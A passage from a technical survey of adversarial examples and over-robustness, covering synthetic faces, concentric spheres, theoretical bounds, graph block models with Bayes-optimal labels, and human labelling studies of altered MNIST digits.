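The RBF SVM shows that a learner can get much closer to the robust optimum from the same samples. However, its accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% across the synthetic datasets, while the linear SVM reached 100% on all of them. The RBF SVM's distances are also less certain. On the eyeglasses data, the attack left 22% of images correctly classified, and the average excludes those images. For the remaining images, a better attack might have found smaller changes.

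On real images, covering five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the network and the linear SVM were also easy to fool, and the RBF SVM was harder to fool. But the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network on CIFAR-10, and nobody knows how robust the optimal classifier is there. Some of the RBF SVM's robustness may come from ignoring useful evidence.

How well the synthetic result applies to real images depends on how realistic the synthetic ones are. They are somewhat blurry, though Richardson and Weiss point out that surveillance footage is too. Networks trained on the synthetic faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real ones, which is evidence that the broad features separating the classes are realistic. It is little evidence that the tiny variances off the sheets are realistic. Those variances determine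 how robust the Bayes classifier is, and Richardson and Weiss set them by hand.

They also tested only variants of one small convolutional design. There seems to be no published replication of the face experiment with newer architectures, so the result is best read as proof that ordinary training can miss a robust optimum, not as a measurement of how often it does.

### Two concentric spheres

A simpler experiment had already shown a similar failure. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The length of an input is enough to classify it perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new points.

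An attack still found errors easily. It moved inputs only along their own sphere, so the true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This experiment shows why distance alone can mislead. The rule that cuts halfway between the spheres, at a length of 1.15, classifies every point on both correctly. Yet moving a point on the inner sphere straight outward by 0.15 changes the rule's answer, so by this measure the perfect rule looks more fragile than the network. The network's errors are real because the altered inputs are still on the inner sphere.

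Gilmer and colleagues prove that any model with errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If a share μ of that sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier. The reason is that each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, a model should collect them in a cap around one pole. A cap holding 1% of the sphere begins only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, and most points lie near the equator.

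In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate therefore allows an average distance of at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million. Networks of very different sizes came close to this limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. Explaining why models are vulnerable on this dataset therefore comes down to explaining why they make any errors at all.

Training data and architecture affect whether a trained network has adversarial examples. A network with one hidden layer and squared activations has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, and it classifies perfectly exactly when all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients fall between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network became perfect. With a million examples, 325 of the coefficients were out of range. Their effects mostly cancelled, leaving an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but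 adversarial examples still existed. Even a network that started out perfect developed them within 1,000 training steps, because the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

The bound does not transfer directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow far more robustness at that error rate.

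### Does high dimension make vulnerability inevitable?

Other theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered data. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and others consider classes spread over the unit cube, where every pixel runs from 0 to 1. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the result, if a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then an input from that class is misclassified, or a change of L2 size at most ε can alter its prediction, with probability at least

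1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's highest density. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and a radius of 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart, so a change of size 1 is tiny.

The theorem counts changes of prediction, which need not be errors, so it covers the Bayes classifier too.

It is also weak when the data are concentrated, because U is then very large. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region, but a robust classifier does exist if the regions are also far enough apart. Richardson and Weiss's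 thin, separated sheets meet both requirements.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) checked the first requirement on three sets of images: vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with its main directions of variation, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

If λ is positive and doesn't fall as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With λ = 0.80 and 3,072 pixel values, the theorem's bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 28, roughly half the cube's diagonal, so it gives no useful information about small changes to these images. Estimating λ required heavy data augmentation to get enough images per class, so its exact values are uncertain, but the bound fails by a wide margin.

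Higher resolution nevertheless made attacks easier in their experiments on 192 trained models. For an undefended classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the classifier on 90% of seed images fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 by 400.

The trend depends on how one measures the change. Converted to total L2 size, those figures rise from about 0.15 to 0.29, because the larger image has 39 times as many pixel values. The per-pixel measure is reasonable for comparing resolutions, since it stays the same when an image and its perturbation are enlarged together. But these numbers don't show that high-resolution models are less robust at a fixed L2 radius.

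Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the data or from the networks. Nobody has verified that real image classes are separated enough for a robust classifier to exist, and they consider this generally intractable to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Richardson and Weiss argue that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for the optimal classifier to be fragile. Unequal variances make it fragile even in two dimensions, yet it is robust on the two noisy faces, which have 49,152 dimensions.

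### Too little data or too little computation

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) give three possible reasons why learners fail to find a robust optimum, if one exists. Learning a robust classifier may require too much data, too much computation, or an algorithm that researchers haven't found yet.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust classification can require more training data than standard classification. Their two classes are normal distributions in d dimensions with opposite means. One training example can be enough for an error rate below 1%, but with any learning algorithm, robustness to an L∞ attack of radius ε requires at least on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

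Suppose d is 10,000 and every coordinate has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 5. A learner that uses a single example as its weight vector misclassifies less than 0.01% of unperturbed inputs, because the noise in its weights averages out over the 10,000 coordinates. An attacker can make that noise add up by moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight. At ε = 0.25, this fools the classifier on about half of inputs. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise enough to stop nearly all such attacks. The Bayes classifier also labels the perturbed inputs correctly, so the successful attacks on the one-example learner cause genuine errors.

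How much data robust learning needs depends on the distribution. When each input coordinate is +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value removes any change smaller than 1, and with that step robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step helped on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training set almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap consistent with a shortage of data.

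Lack of data is a weaker explanation for the face experiment. A million images did not help the network, and the RBF SVM learned a more robust rule from the same datasets. But Richardson and Weiss varied the amount of data only under ordinary training, which does not optimize for robustness, so their result does not show whether adversarial training would have benefited from more images.

Bubeck and colleagues give a general reason to doubt the data explanation. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one that is almost as robust from a number of examples proportional to log N, so 2^d candidates require about d examples.

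Finding a robust classifier may be computationally infeasible, though. They construct a task that a simple linear rule solves accurately but not robustly. They hide the robust signal in a few random directions, where the classes are far apart but agree on many simple averages. Any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many such averages to learn a robust rule. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), gives a task where a maximally robust classifier exists but is hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

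Such tasks prove that computation can be the obstacle, but their designers made them hard on purpose. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle for the synthetic faces, where an off-the-shelf SVM recovered most of the robustness. The spheres task is even easier. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, a linear model that receives the length of the input solves it efficiently, so the difficulty comes from using particular networks.

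### Fragile features and the choices of gradient descent

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an allowed perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features.

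In their main experiment, they slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong label, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary test images with their correct labels. In one version, where the wrong label was always the next class, the new network got 43.7% right, against 10% for guessing. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict labels in natural images. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network.

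A Bayes classifier that relies on fragile features is fragile too, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues and in the data with wide components. Richardson and Weiss present their equal-variance results as evidence for a different cause of fragility, because networks fail there even though the optimal classifier is robust.

Their table suggests that the two explanations are compatible. The linear SVM separates every equal-variance dataset with 100% accuracy, but a change of about 0.6 to a typical smiling face reverses its classification. Its score is a useful, non-robust feature at a radius of 1, by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. A classifier can thus be accurate on these data in either a robust or a fragile way, and its robustness depends on which one it learns.

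Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that under this definition every distribution has non-robust features, because one can always invent a fragile function that matches a robust one on the data. He gives an example with no fragile direction in the ordinary sense. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A standard network, trained on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly every label, changed its prediction on almost all test images under an L∞ perturbation of 0.01.

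Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels had caused the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Wrong labels cannot explain adversarial examples on the synthetic faces, because the Bayes error there is close to zero.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study k clusters in d dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance √d from the origin. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest centre withstands L2 changes of up to about √(d/2), half the distance between two centres. They prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network instead gives each hidden unit a weight vector close to an average of cluster centres. An attacker can then move an input away from all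 the centres of its class at once, and a change on the order of √(d/k) is enough to change the predicted class. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, that is roughly 10 instead of 71.

Li and colleagues also prove that the same kind of network achieves robustness of the best possible order if it is trained to predict the cluster and its prediction is then converted to a class. In their experiments, finer labels also improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The synthetic faces would allow a direct test of this remedy on more realistic images, because the generator can record which component produced each image.

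## Graphs with a known optimal classifier

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as research papers and the citations between them. A common task is to predict a node's class, here a paper's topic, from its features and links. An attacker tries to change the prediction by adding or removing links. A person can judge whether an altered face is still smiling, but cannot see whether a paper's most probable topic is still the same after it gains three links to papers on another topic.

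The perturbation radius for graphs is usually a number of link changes, called a budget. A small budget can still be a large change, because most nodes in citation networks have only a few links. Some researchers therefore also require attacks to preserve the graph's distribution of degrees (the number of links each node has). Gosch and colleagues show why this doesn't ensure that the labels stay the same. Swapping endpoints between a link that joins two nodes of class +1 and a link that joins two nodes of class −1 keeps every node's degree but replaces two links within classes with two links between classes. Repeating the swap can turn a graph with links mostly within classes into one with links mostly between classes.

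They used synthetic graphs instead, for which they could compute the Bayes label before and after every change.

### The block model and its Bayes rule

The contextual stochastic block model builds a graph one node at a time:

1. Flip a fair coin for the new node's label, −1 or +1.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. The two means are K standard deviations apart.
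3. For each existing node, add a link with probability p if the two labels match and q if they differ.

Gosch and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 nodes with 21 features, p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%. Each node then has 3.9 links on average, 3.2 of them to nodes of its own class, which matches Cora, a network of 2,708 papers. They varied K from 0.1, where the features carry almost no information about the label, to 5, where they nearly determine it.

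The task is to classify one new node when the labels of all the others are known. Given the new node's label, its features and each of its possible links are independent, so their contributions to the log-odds simply add up. Only the position x along the line between the two means is informative about the label. At K = 2, x follows the two bell curves of the running example and contributes 2x. A link to a node of class +1 contributes ln(p/q), or about 1.44, and a link to a node of class −1 contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. Missing links also carry a little information, about 0.005 each. If the two classes are equally large, the total is

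log-odds of +1 = 2x + 1.44 · (n₊ − n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of links to each class. The Bayes label is the sign of this sum.

Consider a node at x = 0.3 with three links to class +1 and one to class −1. On the line, the probability of +1 at 0.3 was 65%. The links raise the log-odds from 0.6 to 3.48 and the probability to 97%. Adding one link to class −1 lowers the probability to 88%, and adding a second brings it back to 65% because the links now cancel out. A third lowers it to 30% and changes the Bayes label. For a node at x = 1 with the same initial links, it would take a fourth added link to change the label.

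Removing a link to class +1 has the same effect as adding one to class −1, and it doesn't matter which node of the class the attacker picks. Gosch and colleagues prove that any sequence of these edits changes the Bayes label in the fewest possible steps.

### How few links change the Bayes label

For each K, they generated ten graphs and tested 1,000 new nodes on each, adding links from every test node to nodes of the other class. The table gives the share of test nodes whose Bayes label changed:

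| Links added | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Node's degree | 75.7% | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Node's degree plus two | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The shares fall as K grows because the features become informative enough to classify nearly all nodes without the links. At K = 1, the Bayes classifier is right on 91.7% of nodes with the links, but on only 68.4% without them. At K = 5, it is right on 99.3% without the links.

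Researchers commonly use budgets of this size. Attacks on single nodes commonly allow changes up to about the node's degree. Attacks on whole graphs often allow changes to 5% of all links, which on Cora means 263 changes that the attacker can concentrate wherever they do the most damage. The data therefore badly violate the margin condition at commonly used budgets. At K = 1, a model that never changed its answer within three link changes would pass any conventional test at that budget, yet after this attack it would give the less probable label to nearly half of the nodes it had classified correctly.

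Real networks often have more nodes with very many links than the block model produces. Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiments with a model in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, and found similar over-robustness. In this model, requiring the attack to preserve the degree distribution made almost no difference.

### Measuring over-robustness

To measure how much of a model's apparent robustness persists after the Bayes label has changed, Gosch and colleagues count the link changes its prediction withstands at each node, up to the budget. They divide the count by the node's degree and average over nodes to get R(f). They then repeat the calculation but stop counting where the Bayes label changes, which gives R(f, g). The measure is

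over-robustness = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

Suppose the attack budget equals the node's degree, so that up to four links can be added to the node from the worked case. If a model's prediction stays the same through all four additions, but the Bayes-optimal label stays the same only through the first two, then half of the model's measured robustness at that node is over-robustness.

Finding over-robust examples requires an attack that changes the Bayes label but hardly affects the model's prediction. A weak attack does this by linking the node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. The Bayes classifier uses the neighbours' labels, so these links have their full effect on it despite the similar features. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so adding neighbours with similar features barely changes its output.

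Here are the results at K = 0.5 with a budget equal to the node's degree. The Bayes classifier's accuracy in this setting is 90.3%. Nettack selects the links that do the most damage to a simplified stand-in for the model. GR-BCD uses the gradients of the attacked model itself, so it cannot attack the models that have no entry in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack | Over-robustness, GR-BCD |
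|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |

The network that ignores links gets the highest possible score under the weak attack, because no link change can affect it. The GCN scored 30.3%, which is not far below that maximum. All the other graph networks that Gosch and colleagues tested scored between 29% and 33%.

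The GCN is the same in all three columns. A strong attack usually makes it fail before the Bayes label changes, which leaves little robustness to count as excessive. The 11.4% doesn't refute the 30.3%, because an over-robust example exists if any allowed perturbation has the required effect. Nettack searches for the opposite fault, so it is better at finding adversarial examples, while the weak attack is better at finding over-robust ones.

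### Why label propagation helps

Label propagation starts from the known labels and repeatedly passes each node's label scores along its links, so each node ends up with a weighted mixture of the labels around it. Gosch and colleagues combined it with a GCN by using the GCN's predictions as starting scores for nodes without a known label.

The combination resembles the Bayes rule, which also adds evidence from the node's features to evidence from its neighbours' labels. A link to a node of the other class now shifts the score toward that class even if the two nodes have similar features, so the classifier responds to the links that the weak attack adds. At K = 0.5, this lowers the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% and raises its accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

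The benefit depends on how informative the links are. Label propagation alone is 89.2% accurate at every K because it doesn't use the features. Once the features are strong, adding it to a GCN lowers accuracy, from 96.0% to 94.7% at K = 5.

The success of label propagation is also relevant to the choice of reference. The Bayes classifier here uses the labels of all the existing nodes, while an ordinary GCN predicts from only their features and links. Some of the GCN's over-robustness is therefore due to missing information and not to a badly placed boundary. A reference restricted to features and links would probably change its answer less readily under the weak attack, so the GCN would look less over-robust by comparison. Gosch and colleagues' choice of reference is reasonable if the labels are available at prediction time, since a model that leaves them out ignores good evidence.

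Missing labels may not be the whole explanation. In *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023) studied the harder case where many nodes are unlabelled, so the best label for one node depends on the unknown labels of others. They derived an algorithm that passes probabilities along the links, which they conjecture is optimal and which can be considerably more accurate than published graph networks. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) calculates how far an idealised GCN stays below Bayes-optimal accuracy as the strength of the features and links varies.

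### When the reference changes the ranking

Researchers mostly use robustness scores to compare models, and the reference matters less for these comparisons if the attack is strong. Gosch and colleagues found nearly the same ranking under Nettack with and without the Bayes classifier, and only models that were already close changed places. The two sets of results were also similar under GR-BCD.

The two measures rank the methods differently under DICE, an attack that adds random links to the other class. Label propagation is by far the least robust method at every K by the conventional measure, but it is the most robust for K up to 0.5 when Gosch and colleagues count only changes that preserve the Bayes label. The conventional measure counts a changed answer as a failure even when the correct answer has changed. The rankings also differ under SGA, an attack somewhat weaker than Nettack.

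They also computed a combined score that penalises both faults. No graph network scored best on its own. Depending on K, the best model was label propagation, or a network that ignores links, or the two combined.

None of this makes adversarial examples on graphs an artefact of changed labels. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, designed an attack meant to leave each node's true class alone, and used the same block model and Bayes classifier to check it. Before any attack, the Bayes classifier was right on 92.4% of nodes and a GCN on 72.4%. The table shows what remained afterwards for their attack and three of the five earlier ones they tested:

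| Attack | GCN accuracy | Nodes that keep a correct Bayes label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| EpoAtk | 59.7% | 77.4% |
| GraD | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

Under AHSG, the GCN lost 13.8 percentage points of accuracy, but only 2.1% of nodes lost a correct Bayes label, so changed labels can explain very little of the drop. Under GraD, the GCN lost 13.1 points and 14.1% of nodes lost a correct Bayes label, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the GCN's new errors are real rather than the result of changed labels.

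### No trade-off for a new node

Gosch and colleagues extend Suggala and colleagues' no-trade-off theorem to graphs. The original assumes independent inputs, whereas the right label for a new node depends on the graph it joins. They also add a term for the opposite fault, so the objective becomes

standard error + λ · (λ₁ · adversarial risk + λ₂ · over-robust risk)

where the two risks are the probabilities that a new node admits an adversarial or an over-robust example. If the reference is a Bayes classifier and the model class contains one, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weights. Exact ties between labels must have probability zero.

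The proof follows the original, and the result has the same limits, so it does not guarantee that an accurate classifier will be stable. At K = 1, adding three links changes the optimal classifier's prediction on 46.8% of nodes.

A companion theorem shows that the two robustness terms are not enough without the standard error. A classifier that always predicts the opposite of the Bayes label has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions apply only where the model agrees with the Bayes classifier before the perturbation.

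The theorem covers a single new node in a fully labelled graph. Gosch and colleagues ask whether common graph networks can represent the Bayes rule, but don't settle the question.

### From block models to real graphs

Nobody knows the distribution behind a real citation network, so researchers have to infer over-robustness there. In the block model with K up to 3, changing a node's Bayes label takes, on average, no more link changes than the node has links. Gosch and colleagues used this as a guide and looked for predictions on real graphs that stay the same after far more link changes than the node has links.

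They found many on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers on seven topics. They trained a GCN that classified 87.1% of test papers correctly, then linked each correctly classified paper to more and more papers from one other topic until the prediction changed. Among papers with a single link, the median prediction withstood more than ten added links. They conjecture that the most stable quarter of predictions is over-robust, and attribute the GCN's known vulnerability to the least stable quarter.

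Degree alone cannot establish this, because a paper's text might identify its topic so clearly that ten stray citations should not matter. A rough calculation suggests that the text would have to be extremely clear. Papers in Cora-ML have on average 4.46 links to their own topic and 1.22 to the other six combined. In a block model with those averages and seven equally large topics, two papers on the same topic are about 22 times as likely to be linked as two papers on different topics, so each link shifts the log-odds by about 3.1. If a paper's only link is to its own topic and ten links to another topic are added, its Bayes label stays the same only if its text favours the original topic by more than a trillion to one. Text that conclusive is unlikely to be typical of a dataset on which the GCN gets 13% of papers wrong.

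The calculation treats every link as independent evidence, but real citations are not independent. A paper that borrows one method from a neighbouring field may cite ten papers about that method, and the tenth citation is much weaker evidence of the citing paper's topic than the first. So over-robustness on Cora-ML remains a conjecture, though a plausible one.

The same uncertainty applies to the remedy, label propagation. Adding it to the GCN left accuracy on Cora-ML almost unchanged, at 86.7%, and greatly reduced the number of extremely stable predictions. Gosch and colleagues present this as strong evidence that label propagation reduces over-robustness on real graphs. But without Bayes labels, some of the fall in stability could come from new adversarial examples. The block-model results make their interpretation more likely, since label propagation often improved robustness to adversarial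 examples there.

Real graphs also tend to have few known labels. When only about 5% of the papers in Cora-ML had labels for training, label propagation alone was right 15.1% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing among seven topics. It still reduced the GCN's most extreme stability when the GCN's predictions supplied the missing labels. Relying on known labels is also risky if an attacker can tamper with them. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) study attackers who flip training labels or alter links before training. They describe the scarcity of labels as a central obstacle to proving that predictions are safe from these attacks.

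### Consequences for training and verification

Adversarial training can produce over-robustness if the budget is too large. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 link changes, although most papers in that dataset have fewer than three links. On a small social network, they trained a model that can learn how much weight to give to links, with no limit on link changes per node. The model learned to ignore the links almost entirely, which made it very robust to link changes but useless for learning from the links.

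Their solution was to limit the number of links an attack can change at each node to about half the number the node has. Training against this attack kept accuracy on unaltered Cora-ML graphs at about 83%. It also raised accuracy from 57.0% to 74.4% under an attack with the same per-node limit and a total budget of 25%. The limit makes changed labels rarer but doesn't rule them out. In the block model, a node at x = 0.3 with two links to each class has a log-odds of 0.6, so one added link can change its Bayes label, and the limit allows two.

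Some later work uses tasks where the meaning of an attack is easier to judge. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) uses graphs with simple, interpretable structures and also measures how noticeable some of its attacks are. Other work still defines robustness by whether predictions change. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) treats any change of prediction within the budget as a lack of robustness, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) defines an attack as a slightly different graph that receives a different prediction. Under both definitions, a network that ignores links is perfectly robust to link changes.

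## Human labels on altered handwritten digits

Researchers cannot compute the Bayes label of a real handwritten digit as they did for synthetic faces and graphs, but almost anyone can recognize an altered digit, so a group of people can serve as the reference classifier. The experiments use MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, to test whether a change within the usual perturbation radius can turn one digit into another without changing a robust model's prediction.

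### People instead of a computed rule

The Bayes classifier's conditional class probabilities distinguish a label that barely wins from one that is nearly certain. The percentages from a human vote measure how much people disagree about one image, not how often such images carry each label in the data.

People can also label inputs that the data never contain, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. Suppose whoever collected the inputs on the line threw away everything between −1 and 1. Any cut inside that gap has the same error rate on the remaining data, so every such cut is a Bayes classifier for the filtered data. If people put the cut at 0, they will call a model that cuts at 0.9 wrong on everything from 0 to 0.9, even though the filtered data contain no evidence against that model.

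MNIST has a gap of this kind, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If someone added strokes of brightness 0.4 to close the loops of a white 3 on a black background, many people would read the result as an 8. Chowdhury and Urner's convention gives such an image the label of the nearest region with data, which would probably still be 3. Under L∞, the altered image is 0.4 away from the original 3 but about 0.6 away from an ordinary 8, whose strokes are white where these are grey. Human labels and this convention can therefore disagree about the images that an attacker would make.

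### From reversible networks to a human study

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and others argued in 2018 that networks ignore too many changes in their input, as well as reacting to too many. They used reversible networks, which lose no information before the final layer, so they could recover an image from the network's internal values. They could then change what an image shows, with no limit on the size of the change, without changing the values that decide its label.

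Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, added a limit on the size of the changes and used human labellers. They first studied a problem whose true labels are known, the concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier computes an input's length from 490 coordinates, ignoring the other 10, and is almost perfect on ordinary test points.

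An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the 10 that it does not use, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier labels it "inner". This attack fails on the inner sphere, where the part that the classifier uses can never be longer than 1. On an inner point, the attacker can instead leave the 490 coordinates unchanged and enlarge the other 10 until the point lands on the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner". For a typical point, the first attack needs a change of roughly 0.47 and the second about 0.70. Testing only inner points with ordinary attacks would reveal no errors in this classifier.

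Tramèr and colleagues then extended the work on digits by using a larger radius, images altered by hand and a certified model, and by proposing a theory of where the problem comes from.

### Turning one digit into another

The automated attack does not use the model. Given a test digit, it searches the training digits of other classes, trying rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and moderate shearing and resizing. It picks the version that differs from the test digit in the fewest pixels.

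Most of the remaining differences don't matter. The attack marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters. In one example, changing only one of the three clusters is enough to turn an 8 into a 3. The attack tests every subset of clusters, and a generative model scores how much each result looks like a real digit of the new class. This halves the number of altered pixels, to an average of 25.9 out of 784.

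The L∞ attack is cruder. It chooses a target digit and moves every pixel as far toward it as the radius allows. People using a pixel editor do much better, and Tramèr and colleagues also used a set of digits altered this way.

The radius matters so much for these images because it determines how close in brightness an old stroke and a new one can become. At a radius of 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and a new stroke can reach 0.4, so the two look similar. At 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.3, so the new stroke is less than half as bright as the old one.

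### What people saw

Forty people labelled the images, half of which were unaltered digits. By the stated rule, an altered digit had changed its label if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new one. Tramèr and colleagues report these rates:

| Altered images | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞, radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
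| L∞, radius 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

People labelled unaltered digits almost perfectly. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, all evaluators agreed on the correct label for 98 of 100 unaltered images, and over 90% chose the correct label for the other two.

The first two rates in the table look slightly too high for a 70% threshold. According to the 2019 paper, people agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 L0 images, kept the old label for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. For L∞ at 0.3, they agreed on a new label for 14 and kept the old one for 74. But that paper's table gives 55% and 21%. The later paper combines 55 with the same 34 and 18, which adds up to 107 images instead of 100. The 55 and 21 probably count every image whose most common answer was new, whether or not 70% of people agreed.

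A model that always agreed with people would have to change its answer on all 14 images, so its robust accuracy on these hundred digits at radius 0.3 could be at most 86%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored more than 89% on MNIST at that radius. A three-point gap is weak evidence in a sample of a hundred, but the attack was crude, and a better one would lower the 86% limit.

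### Defended and undefended models

The next comparison uses only the images whose most common human label had changed. An undefended network matched the new human label on 80% of the L0 images, and five defended networks matched it on between 27% and 58%. The defended network built to withstand L0 changes matched it on 38%. On the L∞ images at radius 0.3, the undefended network matched the new label on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius matched it on none. When a model's label differed from the new human label, it was usually the original label, which makes these images over-robust examples relative to people.

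I would not lean on the exact size of the gap.

The L∞ percentages come from about 21 images, so 33% is seven images. The undefended baseline's results also differ between the two papers. In the 2019 paper, it agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images. Two defended networks did slightly better on the L0 images, at 58% and 56%.

Later work supports the direction of the effect. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained one architecture with and without adversarial training at radius 0.3. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 88.9% but lowered agreement with human labels on the hand-made digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

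### A certificate for the old label

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method for training networks that are easy to certify. Each pixel enters the calculation as an interval of brightness values, such as 0 to 0.4 for a black pixel at radius 0.4. The method calculates the range of values that each layer can produce from these intervals. If the correct label's score stays above all the others throughout the final range, no allowed change can alter the prediction. Networks trained this way at radius 0.4 misclassified only 2% to 3% of unaltered digits.

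Tramèr and colleagues tested a network of this kind with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the altered digits. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. Random guessing among ten digits would match about 10% of the time.

In the human study, people changed their label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that never changed its answer would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%.

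The certificate is sound, since the answer did stay the same. But it is a mistake to read 87% as the share of digits on which the network is right whatever the attacker does. By human judgement, that share is at most 12% on the hand-made set. Robust accuracy also gives a misleading ranking of models, since a model that labelled all those images as people do would score at most 12% on them at radius 0.4.

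### Why no simple distance matches people

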